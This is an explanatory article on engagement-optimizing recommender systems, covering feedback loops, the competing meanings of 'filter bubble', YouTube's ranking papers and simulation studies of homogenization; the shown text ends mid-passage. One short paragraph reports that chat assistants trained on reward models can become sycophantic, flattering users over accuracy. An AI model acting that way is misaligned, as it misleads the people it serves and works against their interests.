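# Engagement-optimizing recommender systems and the evidence on filter bubbles

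## Recommender systems, the feedback loop and the meanings of "filter bubble"

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items, such as videos, posts or songs, for each user from a large collection. Recommender systems fill the home page of YouTube and the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok, and they choose much of what Netflix and Spotify show. Most of the large social platforms optimize theirs mainly for engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and reposts. They also train the systems on this behaviour. People can only click on what they see, so a system's recommendations shape the behaviour that it later learns from. Researchers call this cycle a feedback loop.

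Critics blame the feedback loop for showing people less variety, leading them to watch and read a narrower range of things, and changing what they want and believe. People have used "filter bubble" for all three effects, but these are separate claims, and evidence for one does little to establish the others.

### How a feed gets its order

A platform can hold billions of items, too many to score individually for each user. Platforms therefore work in stages, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). A fast, rough step called candidate generation narrows the items to a few hundred. A slower model then estimates how likely the user is to click, like, reply or keep watching, mostly from how similar users responded to similar items. The system sorts the candidates by those estimates and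 makes some adjustments, for instance to stop one account from filling the whole feed. YouTube's ranker is the standard example. X says its For You feed works in much the same way, gathering posts from accounts the user follows and from elsewhere, predicting the probability of each kind of engagement, and ranking the posts by a weighted combination of those probabilities.

People choose those weights, and their choice can change which post ranks higher. In 2018 Facebook counted a reshare thirty times as heavily as a like, according to the leaked documents that Narayanan analysed, and in 2020 it cut the factor to 1.5. A holiday photo might have a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 0.1 per cent chance of a reshare, while a political jibe has chances of 4 per cent and 0.5 per cent. Ignoring the formula's other terms, the photo scores 0.13 and the jibe 0.19 under the 2018 weights, so the jibe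 ranks higher. Under the 2020 weights the photo scores about 0.10 and the jibe about 0.05, so the photo ranks higher.

These numbers do not record what the user says she wants. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop at which five of seven platforms said they already used surveys about individual items. But few people ever see such a survey, and the models that predict the missing answers are weak. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect. Platforms collect behavioural data, by contrast, on every item a user sees. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on over half a million videos.

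Ranking by engagement also keeps people coming back. An algorithmic feed selects and orders posts by predicted engagement or a similar score, while a chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Several platforms have kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years, and Cunningham and colleagues report that those users spent substantially less time on the platform and returned less often.

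Behaviour can be a poor guide to what people want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has emptied it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. In their model, an impulsive self automatically moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and a reflective self decides only when the impulse is absent. Suppose a person wants five videos on average, each worth 2 units to her. Any extra videos are worth nothing to her, and every video she watches takes up time worth 1 unit. If half of all videos trigger the impulse, she watches six on average, for a net benefit of 4 units. If four in five do, she watches nine, for a net benefit of 1 unit. Her sessions are now 50 per cent longer, which a platform would read as success, but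 her benefit has fallen by three quarters. At nine in ten she would watch fourteen and lose 4 units, so if she foresees this she stays away. The platform in this model wants its users to be happy but misreads their behaviour.

Chat assistants raise a related problem. Companies train them using a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to score replies. If the judgements come from users who like to hear that they are right, training can encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

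### Once round the loop

Suppose two videos, A and B, are equally good and would each draw 6 clicks per 100 showings in the long run. A ranker shows each of them 100 times, and A gets 6 clicks while B gets 5. Chance alone commonly moves such a count by two or three clicks, so the gap is not evidence that A is better. But if the ranker always shows the current leader, it now shows only A and collects no new data on B. B's record stays at 5 per 100, which is too low, because only more showings of B could correct it.

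A bad run may pull A's average below 5 per cent. The ranker then shows B instead, and A's average stays at its low point because A is no longer shown. The ranker cannot keep switching forever, because each video's running average has a lowest value that it would ever reach. When the ranker gets to the lower of these two values, it drops that video and never has a reason to return to it. One of two equally good videos ends up with all the showings, and the click data appear to justify this.

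Mathematicians study this as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, and they call the rule that always plays the current leader "greedy". A greedy rule can settle on the worse option. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) prove that even when each user tries several options for her own benefit, there is some positive probability that the users collectively give up on the better one. They also cite earlier proofs that greedy rules come close to the best possible performance when the users who arrive, or their circumstances, are varied enough, because the variety leads the rule to try different options anyway. Real platforms have very varied users, so the two-video example shows how an error can persist but not how often this happens.

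The usual remedy is exploration, which means showing some items whose appeal is uncertain to learn about them. If the ranker reserved one showing in twenty for B, B would collect 100 new showings for every 2,000, and its average would drift up towards 6 per cent. Exploration loses clicks when the uncertain item really is worse. If B's true rate were 5 per cent, the platform would lose one click for every 100 exploratory showings. *PIE* (2023), a paper on the recommender behind Facebook's video service, acknowledges that the search for new interests often makes recommendations less relevant. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) makes the general point that a rule can drive the risk of settling on a worse option to zero only if it keeps exploring, which sacrifices a lot of reward over a limited period.

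The gains from exploration are harder to see. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google experiment on a short-video platform with billions of users. The team split both users and videos at random, so that each group of users saw only its own group of videos. In one group, the recommender reserved slots for new and little-seen videos. Over three months, roughly 50 per cent more videos in that group than in the other earned 10,000 or more positive interactions after their exploratory showings had ended. An ordinary test that splits only the users would have missed this, because a video that one group discovers becomes available to the other group too. The result shows that more videos found an audience, but not that any individual viewer saw a wider range.

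### From the "Daily Me" to the filter bubble

Concern about narrow information is older than engagement-optimizing recommender systems. In *Democracy and the Internet*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001) was concerned mostly with people who filter for themselves, as with the "Daily Me", Nicholas Negroponte's name for a news package whose reader picks every component in advance. Sunstein argued that a democracy needs citizens to encounter material they did not choose and to share some experiences, and that perfect filtering threatens both. He also drew on group polarization, the finding in social psychology that like-minded people tend to hold a more extreme version of their original view after discussing it. People now call such a like-minded audience an echo chamber.

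In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), Eli Pariser attributed the filtering to software. Personalization, he wrote, creates "a unique universe of information for all of us". He also described a "you loop", in which the system's guesses about a person reinforce themselves. The book used "filter bubble" for several different problems. Albert, Leysen and colleagues, in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (2026), identify among them a loss of chance discoveries, indoctrination with one's own ideas, stronger confirmation bias and a surplus of attention-grabbing news about sex, power and gossip.

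Researchers testing Pariser's claim measured different things. Albert and colleagues searched the literature from 2011 to 2024, found 116 relevant empirical studies and coded 40 of them in detail, stopping when further papers added nothing new to their coding scheme. They identified three recurring meanings of "filter bubble", which correspond closely to the three claims about the loop.

Studies of an "algorithmic exposure bubble" look at the system's output. One compared the topics and political leanings of the articles that two news websites recommended. This category corresponds to exposure narrowing, in which the system shows a user a less varied set of items than a stated comparison would. Studies of a "user-behavior-narrowing bubble" look at what people click and consume. This corresponds to consumption narrowing, in which the user watches, reads or hears a less varied set of items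 than in a stated comparison. Studies of a "preference-reinforcement bubble" look at tastes and opinions over time. This corresponds only loosely to preference change, a shift in what the user wants or believes caused by what the system showed, because the review also counts studies in which existing preferences stabilize rather than change.

The 40 studies are not a representative sample, so the review cannot show which meaning is most common, and it was not designed to weigh the evidence. It does help explain why studies of "the filter bubble" seem to contradict each other. One study can find that recommendations are narrow while another finds that people read as widely as before, and both can be right. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, insist on the last link in the loop, arguing that there is a problem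 only if what people see changes what they think. That goes a little far, since someone who never hears of a subject may lose something without changing her mind about anything. But they are right to call for consistent measures of what people engage with, see and think. In 2023 they knew of no study of real users that had demonstrated the whole loop.

Homogenization means that different users' consumption becomes more alike, as when a system recommends the same hits to everyone. Pariser's "unique universe" would have the opposite effect, but either could leave each person with less variety.

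### Narrower than what?

Any claim that recommendations narrow what a user sees or does depends on a counterfactual, which is what the same user would have seen or done without them. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers choose a stand-in, and the choice can reverse the finding. For example, suppose a woman follows ten accounts that post equally often, nine of which share her politics. Her chronological feed is 90 per cent like-minded. An algorithmic feed that adds posts from strangers is 80 per cent like-minded, and a random draw from the whole platform would be 50 per cent. The algorithm has widened her exposure compared with the chronological feed but narrowed it compared with the platform as a whole.

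Measuring the share of posts from political opponents in a feed can also give the opposite result from counting them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 paper on Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016, and who saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day than others. If 10 per cent of the posts in an algorithmic feed came from political opponents, and 12 per cent in a chronological one, the chronological feed would look more open by share. But a user who saw 100 posts a day in the algorithmic feed would see 10 opposing posts there, and only about 7 among the roughly 62 posts in the chronological feed.

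The chronological feed is itself an algorithm with its own biases, as Narayanan points out, and it favours the accounts that post most, so it is not a neutral baseline. Comparing it with a ranked feed also doesn't isolate the effect of engagement optimization, because the feeds differ in other ways. Many internal analyses at platforms found that posts with high predicted engagement tend to be of lower quality. But in an experiment on Twitter, users on the chronological feed saw a rate of "marginally abusive" posts about 8 per cent higher than other users did. Cunningham and colleagues note that this is probably because the ranked feed also contained terms that push down poor content.

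To judge whether a recommender narrows what people consume, the right comparison is what they would choose without it. A person who loves chess will watch a lot of chess anyway, so heavy chess viewing alone is not evidence that the algorithm narrowed their viewing. Audits cannot supply this comparison because they record what a platform recommends to test accounts or volunteers following set rules rather than personal tastes. Stray and colleagues warn that automated accounts that always watch the same kind of video, or pick at random, can greatly overstate how much extreme material real people would get.

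Showing that a feed changes people's preferences requires comparing them with similar people who have a different media diet, including from other media. Newspapers and television had slants too, and people still talk to friends and family whatever their feed contains. Sunstein has shifted his own view in response to the evidence. According to a book review from the Richmond Fed, he cites work by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, who found that online users have only a small preference for outlets that match their politics, and he concedes that most people do not consume news in a partisan way. In an interview on the Harvard Law School website about his later book *#Republic*, he declined to say that people are now more isolated from diversity than before, but he was still troubled that many people like to isolate themselves.

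### How to read an experiment

In a randomized experiment, researchers randomly assign people to groups, such as an algorithmic or a chronological feed. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, so a later difference larger than chance would produce is an effect of the assignment. Some participants will ignore their assignment. The intention-to-treat effect is the average difference between the groups as assigned, including people who didn't comply. Including them keeps the groups comparable but can understate the feed's effect on those who use it. If a fifth of one group switches back immediately and is unaffected, an intention-to-treat effect of 0.04 corresponds to an effect of 0.05 among those who stayed.

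Those figures are in standard deviations (s.d.), a measure of spread that lets researchers compare outcomes on different scales. For many traits, about two thirds of people lie within one s.d. of the average. Affective polarization, which studies often measure, is the gap between warmth towards one's own party and warmth towards the other, each often rated from 0 to 100. If that gap has an s.d. of 25 points, an effect of 0.04 s.d. changes it by one point.

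A null result means that the data are compatible with an effect of zero. How much it rules out depends on the range of other effects the data are compatible with. A range from −0.03 to +0.05 s.d. rules out large effects, while a range from −0.4 to +0.5 s.d. rules out very little. As a rule of thumb, detecting an effect takes about 16 people per group divided by the square of the effect in s.d., which is 1,600 people per group for an effect of 0.1 s.d. and 40,000 for 0.02. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that changes to ranking seldom shift attitudes such as polarization or well-being enough for typical experiments to detect.

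Experiments on feeds have produced conflicting results, and those on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election are part of that dispute. A null result can miss a real effect because of the baseline, the sample size or the length of the trial, and for two other reasons. First, as Stray and colleagues stress, an average near zero can hide a large effect on a few people or a slow one that builds up over years. Second, an experiment changes the feeds of some users while everyone else, including the people who write the posts, carries on as before. If engagement ranking changes what politicians and newspapers choose to publish, that affects both the treatment and control groups, so comparing them will not show the effect.

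## YouTube's ranking system: learning from clicks and watch time

Google's engineers have published several papers on how YouTube chooses videos. The papers show where the feedback loop enters a working recommender and what the engineers did to weaken it. They also report live tests on YouTube's viewers, but Google decided what to measure and publish, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests, so the results are the company's claims about its own product.

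### The system in 2016

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes two neural networks, one that generates candidate videos and one that ranks them. It is the most detailed description of the system, but it is ten years old, and Google has since replaced parts of the system.

The candidate generator learned to predict which of a million videos a user would watch next. Its input included the user's 50 most recent watches and 50 most recent searches, along with region, age and gender. The engineers counted a completed video as a success. They also had thumbs-up clicks and survey answers, but so few that these gave almost no information about obscure videos.

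Some of the YouTube engineers' choices weakened the feedback loop between the system's recommendations and its training data. They trained on all YouTube viewing, including videos embedded on other websites, not just viewing that came from recommendations. Otherwise, they wrote, new videos would struggle to surface. If people found a video through a friend's link, the system could detect that and recommend the video to similar users. They also took the same number of training examples from each user, so that a small group of heavy viewers did not dominate. Because a model trained on several weeks of data tends to predict a video's average popularity over those weeks, they gave the model the age of each example and set that age to zero when it made recommendations.

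The ranker used hundreds of features, and the most informative ones described what the user had done with similar items, such as how many videos they had watched from the same channel and when they had last watched one on the same topic. These features create a short feedback loop within a single account, since watching one recommended video from a channel can raise the scores of the channel's other videos. Another feature reduced repetition by moving a video down on the next page load if the system had recently shown it and the user had ignored it.

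### From clicks to minutes

Covington and colleagues usually ranked videos by a simple function of expected watch time per showing. They did not rank by the chance of a click because that often promoted deceptive videos that people clicked and then abandoned. To estimate watch time, they used a weighted form of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting the probability of a yes-or-no outcome.

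Take N showings of a video, of which k led to a click, and let p be the estimated probability of a click. Ordinary logistic regression chooses the p that maximizes

k log p + (N − k) log(1 − p).

The best p satisfies p/(1 − p) = k/(N − k). The left-hand side is the odds of a click, meaning the number of clicks for each showing without one. The engineers weighted each clicked showing by the time the user then spent watching, T, and gave each unclicked showing a weight of 1. The sum of the watch times, ΣT, therefore replaces k in the first term, and the best p now satisfies

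p/(1 − p) = ΣT/(N − k).

Dividing the top and bottom of the right-hand side by N gives the average watch time per showing divided by 1 − P, where P is the click rate. If few showings lead to clicks, 1 − P is close to 1, so the odds are close to the average watch time per showing.

For example, YouTube might show videos A and B 1,000 times each. A gets 100 clicks, each followed by 2 minutes of viewing, so its odds are 200 minutes watched divided by 900 impressions without a click, or 0.22. B gets 50 clicks, each followed by 6 minutes of viewing, so its odds are 300/950, or 0.32. B ranks higher even though it gets half as many clicks.

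The true averages are 0.20 minutes per showing for A and 0.30 for B, so the odds are 11 per cent too high for A and 5 per cent too high for B. This error grows with the click rate and could change the order. For example, a video with a 30 per cent click rate and 1 minute per click averages 0.30 minutes per showing and has odds of 0.43. It would rank above a video with a 5 per cent click rate and 7 minutes per click, which averages 0.35 minutes but has odds of 0.37. The engineers say that YouTube's click rates are low enough for the approximation to hold.

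This objective favours videos that people watch for a long time. A two-minute video that answers a question perfectly adds at most 2 minutes of watch time per click, so it needs at least three times as many clicks to match a video that people watch for 6 minutes.

### From minutes to satisfaction

YouTube had moved towards watch time before the 2016 paper, and in August 2012 it published a post explaining this focus to video makers. In a later blog post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube says that views fell by 20 per cent as soon as it added watch time to its recommendations. The fall is consistent with the example, since ranking B above A gives up clicks to gain minutes. The company presents the fall as a loss it accepted to give viewers more value, though more minutes per visit also suit a business that sells advertising.

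In the same post, YouTube concedes that watch time can also be misleading, for example when someone stays up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. It therefore asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and uses their answers to measure what it calls "valued watchtime". As on other platforms, most views are never rated.

Tubefilter (2018) reported that Pew Research Center researchers made 174,117 "random walks" through YouTube. Each walk started with a random video from one of 14,000 English-language channels with more than 250,000 subscribers, and then followed the recommendations. The recommended videos became progressively longer and more popular. About 64 per cent of the recommendations had more than a million views, and only 5 per cent had fewer than 50,000.

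The drift towards longer videos fits a watch-time objective, but the random walks cannot show that the objective caused it. They all began at large channels and did not reflect any user's preferences. The drift towards popular videos suggests homogenization rather than a personal filter bubble.

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules and videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those that promote fake miracle cures or claim that the earth is flat. YouTube does not remove these videos, and people can still search for them. The change limits the engagement objective, because a borderline video can lose recommendations even if people click on it and watch it to the end. Findings from before 2019 therefore describe a different system. Researchers have used audits and viewing records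 to test whether the earlier system led viewers to extreme content.

### Position bias

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) described a ranker that predicted both engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and what the engineers called satisfaction, such as likes, dismissals and ratings. The system multiplied these predictions together, using weights that engineers tuned by hand. It scored each video separately. The researchers noted that scoring pairs or lists of videos could make recommendations more diverse, but judged it too slow for a live system with hundreds of candidates per request.

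YouTube's engineers also acknowledged that the system can reinforce its own rankings, because a user may click on a video simply because it is at the top of the list, even if she would have preferred another. Suppose everyone notices the top slot but only two in five people notice the fifth, and that two videos would each attract clicks from 5 per cent of the people who notice them. After 1,000 showings each, the video in the top slot has 50 clicks and the one in fifth place has 20. A ranker trained on those counts scores the top video two and a half times as high, although both are equally appealing. It then keeps that video on top and collects more data with the same bias.

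To correct this position bias, the engineers added a small side network that takes in the video's position. Its output adjusts the main network's prediction during training. The side network can then account for the clicks a video gets from being near the top, so the main network can estimate how much the user would like the video wherever it appeared. YouTube ranks new candidates by the main network's estimate.

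The method is convenient because it needs no randomized experiment, but this is also a weakness. The previous ranker tended to put good videos near the top, so the two networks have little basis for separating the effects of quality and position unless similar videos appear in different slots. In live tests on YouTube, the correction significantly raised engagement. This is evidence that position had distorted some of the old ranker's predictions, but engagement does not measure how much the feedback loop had weakened. The correction also could not help videos that never appeared on the page.

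### Learning from the previous system's choices

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) addresses the problem of videos that earlier systems had rarely shown. It describes work on one of YouTube's many candidate generators, which used reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system's choices to increase a reward. The reward reflected what users did over the next 4 to 10 hours, and a recommendation that nobody clicked earned no reward. The system's "policy" was its probability of recommending each video to a given user. New data reached the model within 24 hours, but they came from older policies.

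They illustrated the danger with ten imaginary items worth 1 to 10 points. The old policy favours the worst items, choosing the 1-point item 18 per cent of the time and the 10-point item 2 per cent of the time. Without a correction, the new policy ends up choosing each item in proportion to its value multiplied by how often the old policy showed it. It chooses the 5-point and 6-point items about 14 per cent of the time each, and the 10-point item less than 5 per cent of the time. With the correction, the new policy settles on the 10-point item.

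The correction multiplies each recorded event by the ratio of the probability that the new policy would recommend the video to the probability that the old one did. If the old system would have shown a video to this user one time in 100 and the new one would show it one time in ten, a click on that video counts as ten clicks. Since YouTube had no record of the old probabilities, the engineers trained a second model to estimate them. They also capped the ratio at about 20, because a chance click on a rarely shown video could otherwise have an enormous effect. In a live test, raising the cap to about 150 cut viewing time by 0.52 per cent.

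In the live test of the correction, the uncorrected model showed what the engineers called a "rich get richer" effect, nominating videos simply because the old system had nominated them heavily. The correction nearly tripled the share of nominations that went to videos outside the top ranks. The number of videos viewed rose by 0.53 per cent, with no detectable change in viewing time. Chen and colleagues took this to mean that people were enjoying themselves more, but people would also view more videos in the same time if they gave up on them sooner.

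The tripling is good evidence that a recommender can copy its predecessor's tendencies, but it is of little use for judging whether exposure narrows. It was measured in one generator's nominations, before ranking, and across all viewers together rather than in the variety each viewer saw. The test group was also small, so nearly all the training data still came from people using the old system. The test therefore could not show what happens after many rounds in which a system learns from its own recommendations, which researchers have studied with simulations.

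Reweighting can't help a video that the old system never showed, because there is no event to reweight. The engineers therefore added exploration by having the system sample from its most probable choices instead of always taking the top ones. They thought that picking videos completely at random would produce inappropriate recommendations. Sampling alone made no detectable difference to viewing time. They then split users into groups of 90, 5 and 5 per cent, and only the third group received sampled recommendations. They trained one model on data from the first two groups and another on data from the first and third. Both models had the same amount of data, but the one with exploratory data increased viewing time by 0.07 per cent.

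Another change accounted for YouTube recommending a page of videos at once. The ordinary correction keeps pushing up the single best video until it has nearly all the probability. The "top-K" correction of the paper's title multiplies each update by K(1 − p)^(K − 1), where p is the video's current probability and K is roughly the number of slots. With K at 16, a video with a probability of 1 per cent gets an update about 14 times as large, while one at 50 per cent gets almost none, which leaves room for other videos to rise. In a simulation with two slots and two good items, worth 10 and 9 points, the ordinary correction put almost all the probability on the first, while the new one split it roughly 0.6 to 0.4, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which took the figures from the original chart.

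On YouTube, the top-K correction increased viewing time by 0.85 per cent and reduced the number of videos viewed by 0.16 per cent. This was the largest gain in viewing time of the three changes. The gains can't be added together, because the engineers tested each change against a system that already included the earlier successful ones. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) builds on the method by extending the reweighting across several recommendations in a row.

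### Language models

By 2025 YouTube was also using a large language model to generate candidates. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google adapted its Gemini model to do this. Each video receives a "Semantic ID", a short sequence of codes computed from its content, and the engineers trained the coding model to give similar codes to videos that people often watch together. They then trained Gemini on equal parts viewing histories and video descriptions, so that it could handle the codes alongside ordinary words. Finally, they trained it to output the ID of the video a user clicked on next, given roughly the user's last 100 watches.

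The new model still learns from logged clicks, and YouTube keeps updating it with fresh engagement data. The engineers drew more training examples from clicks that scored highly on a hand-designed reward. The training formula they give has no term for how often earlier systems had shown each video, the quantity the 2018 correction was based on.

YouTube's engineers report that PLUM drew on far more of the catalogue than the best existing candidate generator. It took 2.6 times as many different videos to account for 95 per cent of its long-form showings, and 13 times as many for Shorts, YouTube's short videos. This is evidence against homogenization, but it does not show whether each viewer saw more variety. A system that showed each person videos on a single topic, different from everyone else's, would also score well. The engineers mention that their method of picking the final IDs performed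 better than random selection "at the cost of some diversity".

Google reported that PLUM's recommendations for long-form videos had a click rate 1.42 times that of the older generator. People spent 28 per cent less time on each view but watched a larger fraction of each video, which implies that PLUM was recommending shorter ones. It also reported a live test in which YouTube added PLUM's candidates to the pool and compared the result with giving the older generator the same number of extra places. Views rose by 0.80 per cent for long-form videos and 0.39 per cent for Shorts, while YouTube's satisfaction measure rose by 0.06 and 0.39 per cent respectively.

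Semantic IDs have spread to ranking as well. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), a tutorial that uses YouTube's ranker as one of its two main examples, reports that Google, Meta and the Chinese video company Kuaishou have added them to ranking models, and that they improve results for items with little or no history. A new video shares codes with older ones, so the ranker can apply what it learned from clicks on those. This gives new videos a better start than the two-video loop did, though a video unlike anything already on the site benefits less.

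## Simulated users with fixed tastes: how retraining affects variety

Simulations can cover the many rounds of retraining that YouTube's live tests left out. A researcher writes rules for how imaginary users choose, lets a recommender serve them, retrains it on their choices and repeats the cycle. She knows the users' tastes because she set them, and she can rerun the same users without the recommender to see what they would have chosen. But the results are only as realistic as the rules. The simplest simulations keep tastes fixed, so a recommender can change what users consume but not what they want. Others let tastes change as well.

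### A hundred users and six recommenders

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users choosing from a catalogue that grows by ten items at every step. Each item has a value, or utility, to each user:

V = P + Q.

P is the part of an item's value, V, that the user knows before choosing it, and Q is the part she discovers afterwards. The platform observes neither. Twenty numbers describe each user's tastes and another twenty describe each item's attributes, and V is high when the tastes and attributes match. Some tastes are much more common than others.

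At every step, each user picks one item that she has not picked before. She takes the one with the highest value of

n^(−0.8) × P,

where n is the item's position in her list. The first factor is 1 for the top item, 0.57 for the second and 0.16 for the tenth, so an item in tenth place has to look more than six times as good as the top one to win. P averages 98 per cent of V, which means that these users know very well what they would enjoy. Nearly all their mistakes come from the order of the list.

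Four of the six recommenders resemble real ones. The popularity recommender ranks items by how many users have chosen them. Content filtering recommends items that share attributes with the user's past choices. Social filtering promotes what a user's contacts chose, and matrix factorization infers hidden tastes from the pattern of who chose what. The other two are for comparison. One ranks items at random, and the "ideal" one ranks them by V, which no real platform knows. All six lists also contain new items, which represent things people find on their own.

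The simulations compared two training schedules. In the first, users spent 50 steps choosing among new items in random order, the recommender trained once on those choices, and the users continued for another 50 steps. In the second, the recommender started after 10 steps and retrained at each of the remaining 90. The results are averages over ten runs.

To measure homogenization, the researchers paired each user with the user whom the recommender rated as most similar, and computed the Jaccard index of the pair:

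J = (items that both chose) / (items that at least one of them chose).

If two users have each made 50 choices and 10 are the same, they have chosen 90 different items between them, so J is 10/90, or 0.11. People with similar tastes should make some of the same choices, so the researchers subtracted the J that the same two users reached with the ideal recommender. The remainder is the overlap that their tastes do not explain.

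After a single round of training, users became slightly more alike than their tastes warranted and then drifted back. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one raised the overlap above the ideal level, and the excess grew with the number of cycles. The same recommenders also raised the overlap between users paired at random. Popularity ranking raised it most and content filtering least, with matrix factorization and social filtering in between.

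Chaney and colleagues conclude that retraining leads users to consume "a more narrow range of items", but their simulation shows homogenization across users, not a narrower range for each individual. Every user picks one new item per step, so after 100 steps each has consumed exactly 100 different items, whichever recommender they had.

### Why users grow alike without gaining

Suppose film X is worth 0.6 to Anna and 0.4 to Ben, and film Y is worth 0.6 to Ben. A recommender with little data ranks X first and Y second for both of them. Anna picks X. Ben compares 0.4 for X with 0.57 × 0.6, or 0.34, for Y in second place, so he also picks X, although Y is worth 0.2 more to him. The log now contains the same choice for both and no record of Ben's preference for Y. At the next retraining, the recommender therefore treats Ben as more like Anna than he is and offers him more of what she chose.

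The damage is limited if the recommender trains only once, probably because users finish the best of the old items and new ones keep arriving. When it retrains at every step, each model learns from choices that the previous model's mistakes influenced.

The simulation supports this account for individual users. Those who got less value than the ideal recommender would have given them also tended to overlap more with their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that users with unusual tastes may lose most, because a model with few hidden factors represents them badly. But the loss is relative to a recommender that knows users' true preferences, so it does not show that these users would have been better off with no recommender. The "Decreases Utility" in the title therefore overstates the result.

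Homogenization also differs from concentration, which the researchers measured with the Gini coefficient. The coefficient is 0 when users consume all items equally often and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all consumption. Matrix factorization and content filtering homogenized users to a similar degree, but matrix factorization concentrated consumption on fewer items. In a preliminary test, reweighting the logged choices, which is related to the correction YouTube's engineers used, raised utility and reduced homogenization.

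### Rebuilding the simulation

In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) built a general software tool for simulations of this kind and used it to repeat the study. They worked from the published description rather than the original code, and ran 400 trials instead of ten for each recommender under each schedule. Their curves did not match the originals exactly, but the pattern was the same: mild homogenization after one round of training, much more with repeated training, and little difference between the random and ideal recommenders.

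The published description left some details open, such as whether a new item stays in a user's list after its first appearance. Lucherini and colleagues tried many versions and chose the one that came closest to the original results, so their replication is less independent than it looks. They showed that the result is reproducible, but not that it holds under every reasonable reading of the rules.

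They also replaced the stream of random new items with creators who make more of whatever users have just picked. Each creator started with many kinds of item and ended up producing only a few. This happened under every recommender, including the random one, but the effect was stronger under popularity ranking and social filtering. Most of the simulations they surveyed hold creators fixed, so they can't show variety lost in this way. A Jaccard index can also fail to detect the loss. If two users each follow a different creator and the creators drift towards each other, what the users consume becomes more similar, but they still have no items in common.

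The evidence that these creators made users more alike is harder to follow. The researchers report that the average distance between users' typical items rose above the ideal level, which seems to mean that users grew apart.

### The diversity paradox

Recommendations can make each person's consumption more varied while concentrating the group's consumption on fewer items. Suppose four readers each read two books that none of the others read, for eight titles in all. A recommender then leads each of them to drop one of those books and read the same two bestsellers. Each reader now reads three books instead of two, but the group reads six titles instead of eight, and two thirds of all the reading goes to the bestsellers.

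Researchers call this the diversity paradox and usually trace it to *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, a 2009 article by Daniel Fleder and Kartik Hosanagar. Hosanagar and Dokyun Lee later found the same pattern in a randomized experiment at an online retailer.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, reproduced the paradox using records of real Amazon purchases. Their simulated shoppers buy the same number of items as the real shoppers did, on the same days. For each purchase, a shopper picks from the recommender's list of 20 items with probability η, the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses without the recommender. The simulation covers two years and retrains the recommenders every simulated month.

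The team measured variety with two Gini coefficients. The individual coefficient measures how unevenly a shopper spreads her purchases over the things she buys, and the collective coefficient measures how unevenly all purchases are spread across the catalogue. As η went from 0 to 1, the individual coefficient fell by between 11 and 35 per cent, depending on the recommender, which the team counts as more variety. For most recommenders the collective coefficient rose, meaning that purchases were spread less evenly across the catalogue. LightGCN cut collective diversity by 28 per cent and more than doubled the average overlap between shoppers. NeuMF, the most accurate recommender, left collective diversity about the same and reduced the overlap by a third.

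Greater "individual diversity" may mean little here. LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular items to everyone. A shopper who used to buy mainly one or two things now spread her purchases over those 20, and her Gini coefficient improved.

### Variety over time

Four months later the same group published *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), which argues that the paradox is mostly a product of looking only at the end of a run. They tested eight recommenders on Amazon purchases by 1,021 people across 1,448 items, and on the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm, covering 9,254 artists. The Amazon "items" appear to be product categories, such as coffee, rather than single products. The recommenders trained on the first months of real data and then ran for 24 simulated months, five times for each setting, with η at 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8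 and 1.

At the end of the runs, individual consumption was again more even at higher adoption rates. The effect was large on Last.fm and slight on Amazon, where some recommenders made consumption a little less even at middling adoption rates. The two also differed in collective consumption. On Amazon, the SpectralCF recommender raised the collective Gini coefficient from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption, and three of the eight recommenders more than doubled the overlap between shoppers. On Last.fm, the overlap rose by at most 15 per cent, and the most popular music gained almost no new listeners.

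The team then tracked the simulations month by month, and the individual Gini coefficient rose throughout, on both datasets and at every adoption rate. Higher adoption lowered the coefficient's starting level but hardly changed how it rose over time. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gain in individual diversity is "illusory" and that the feedback loop progressively narrows what people consume, however much they rely on the recommender.

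### The same decline without a recommender

The adoption rates include η = 0, at which the recommender has no influence on what anyone buys or plays. The paper gives no separate figures for that case, but it reports a similar rise at every rate. Something else must be driving the trend, and the rules for unaided choice are an obvious candidate.

A user who chooses for herself draws from a set of candidates made up of 40 per cent globally popular items, 40 per cent items from her own past and 20 per cent items she has never tried. She then favours items with a high score:

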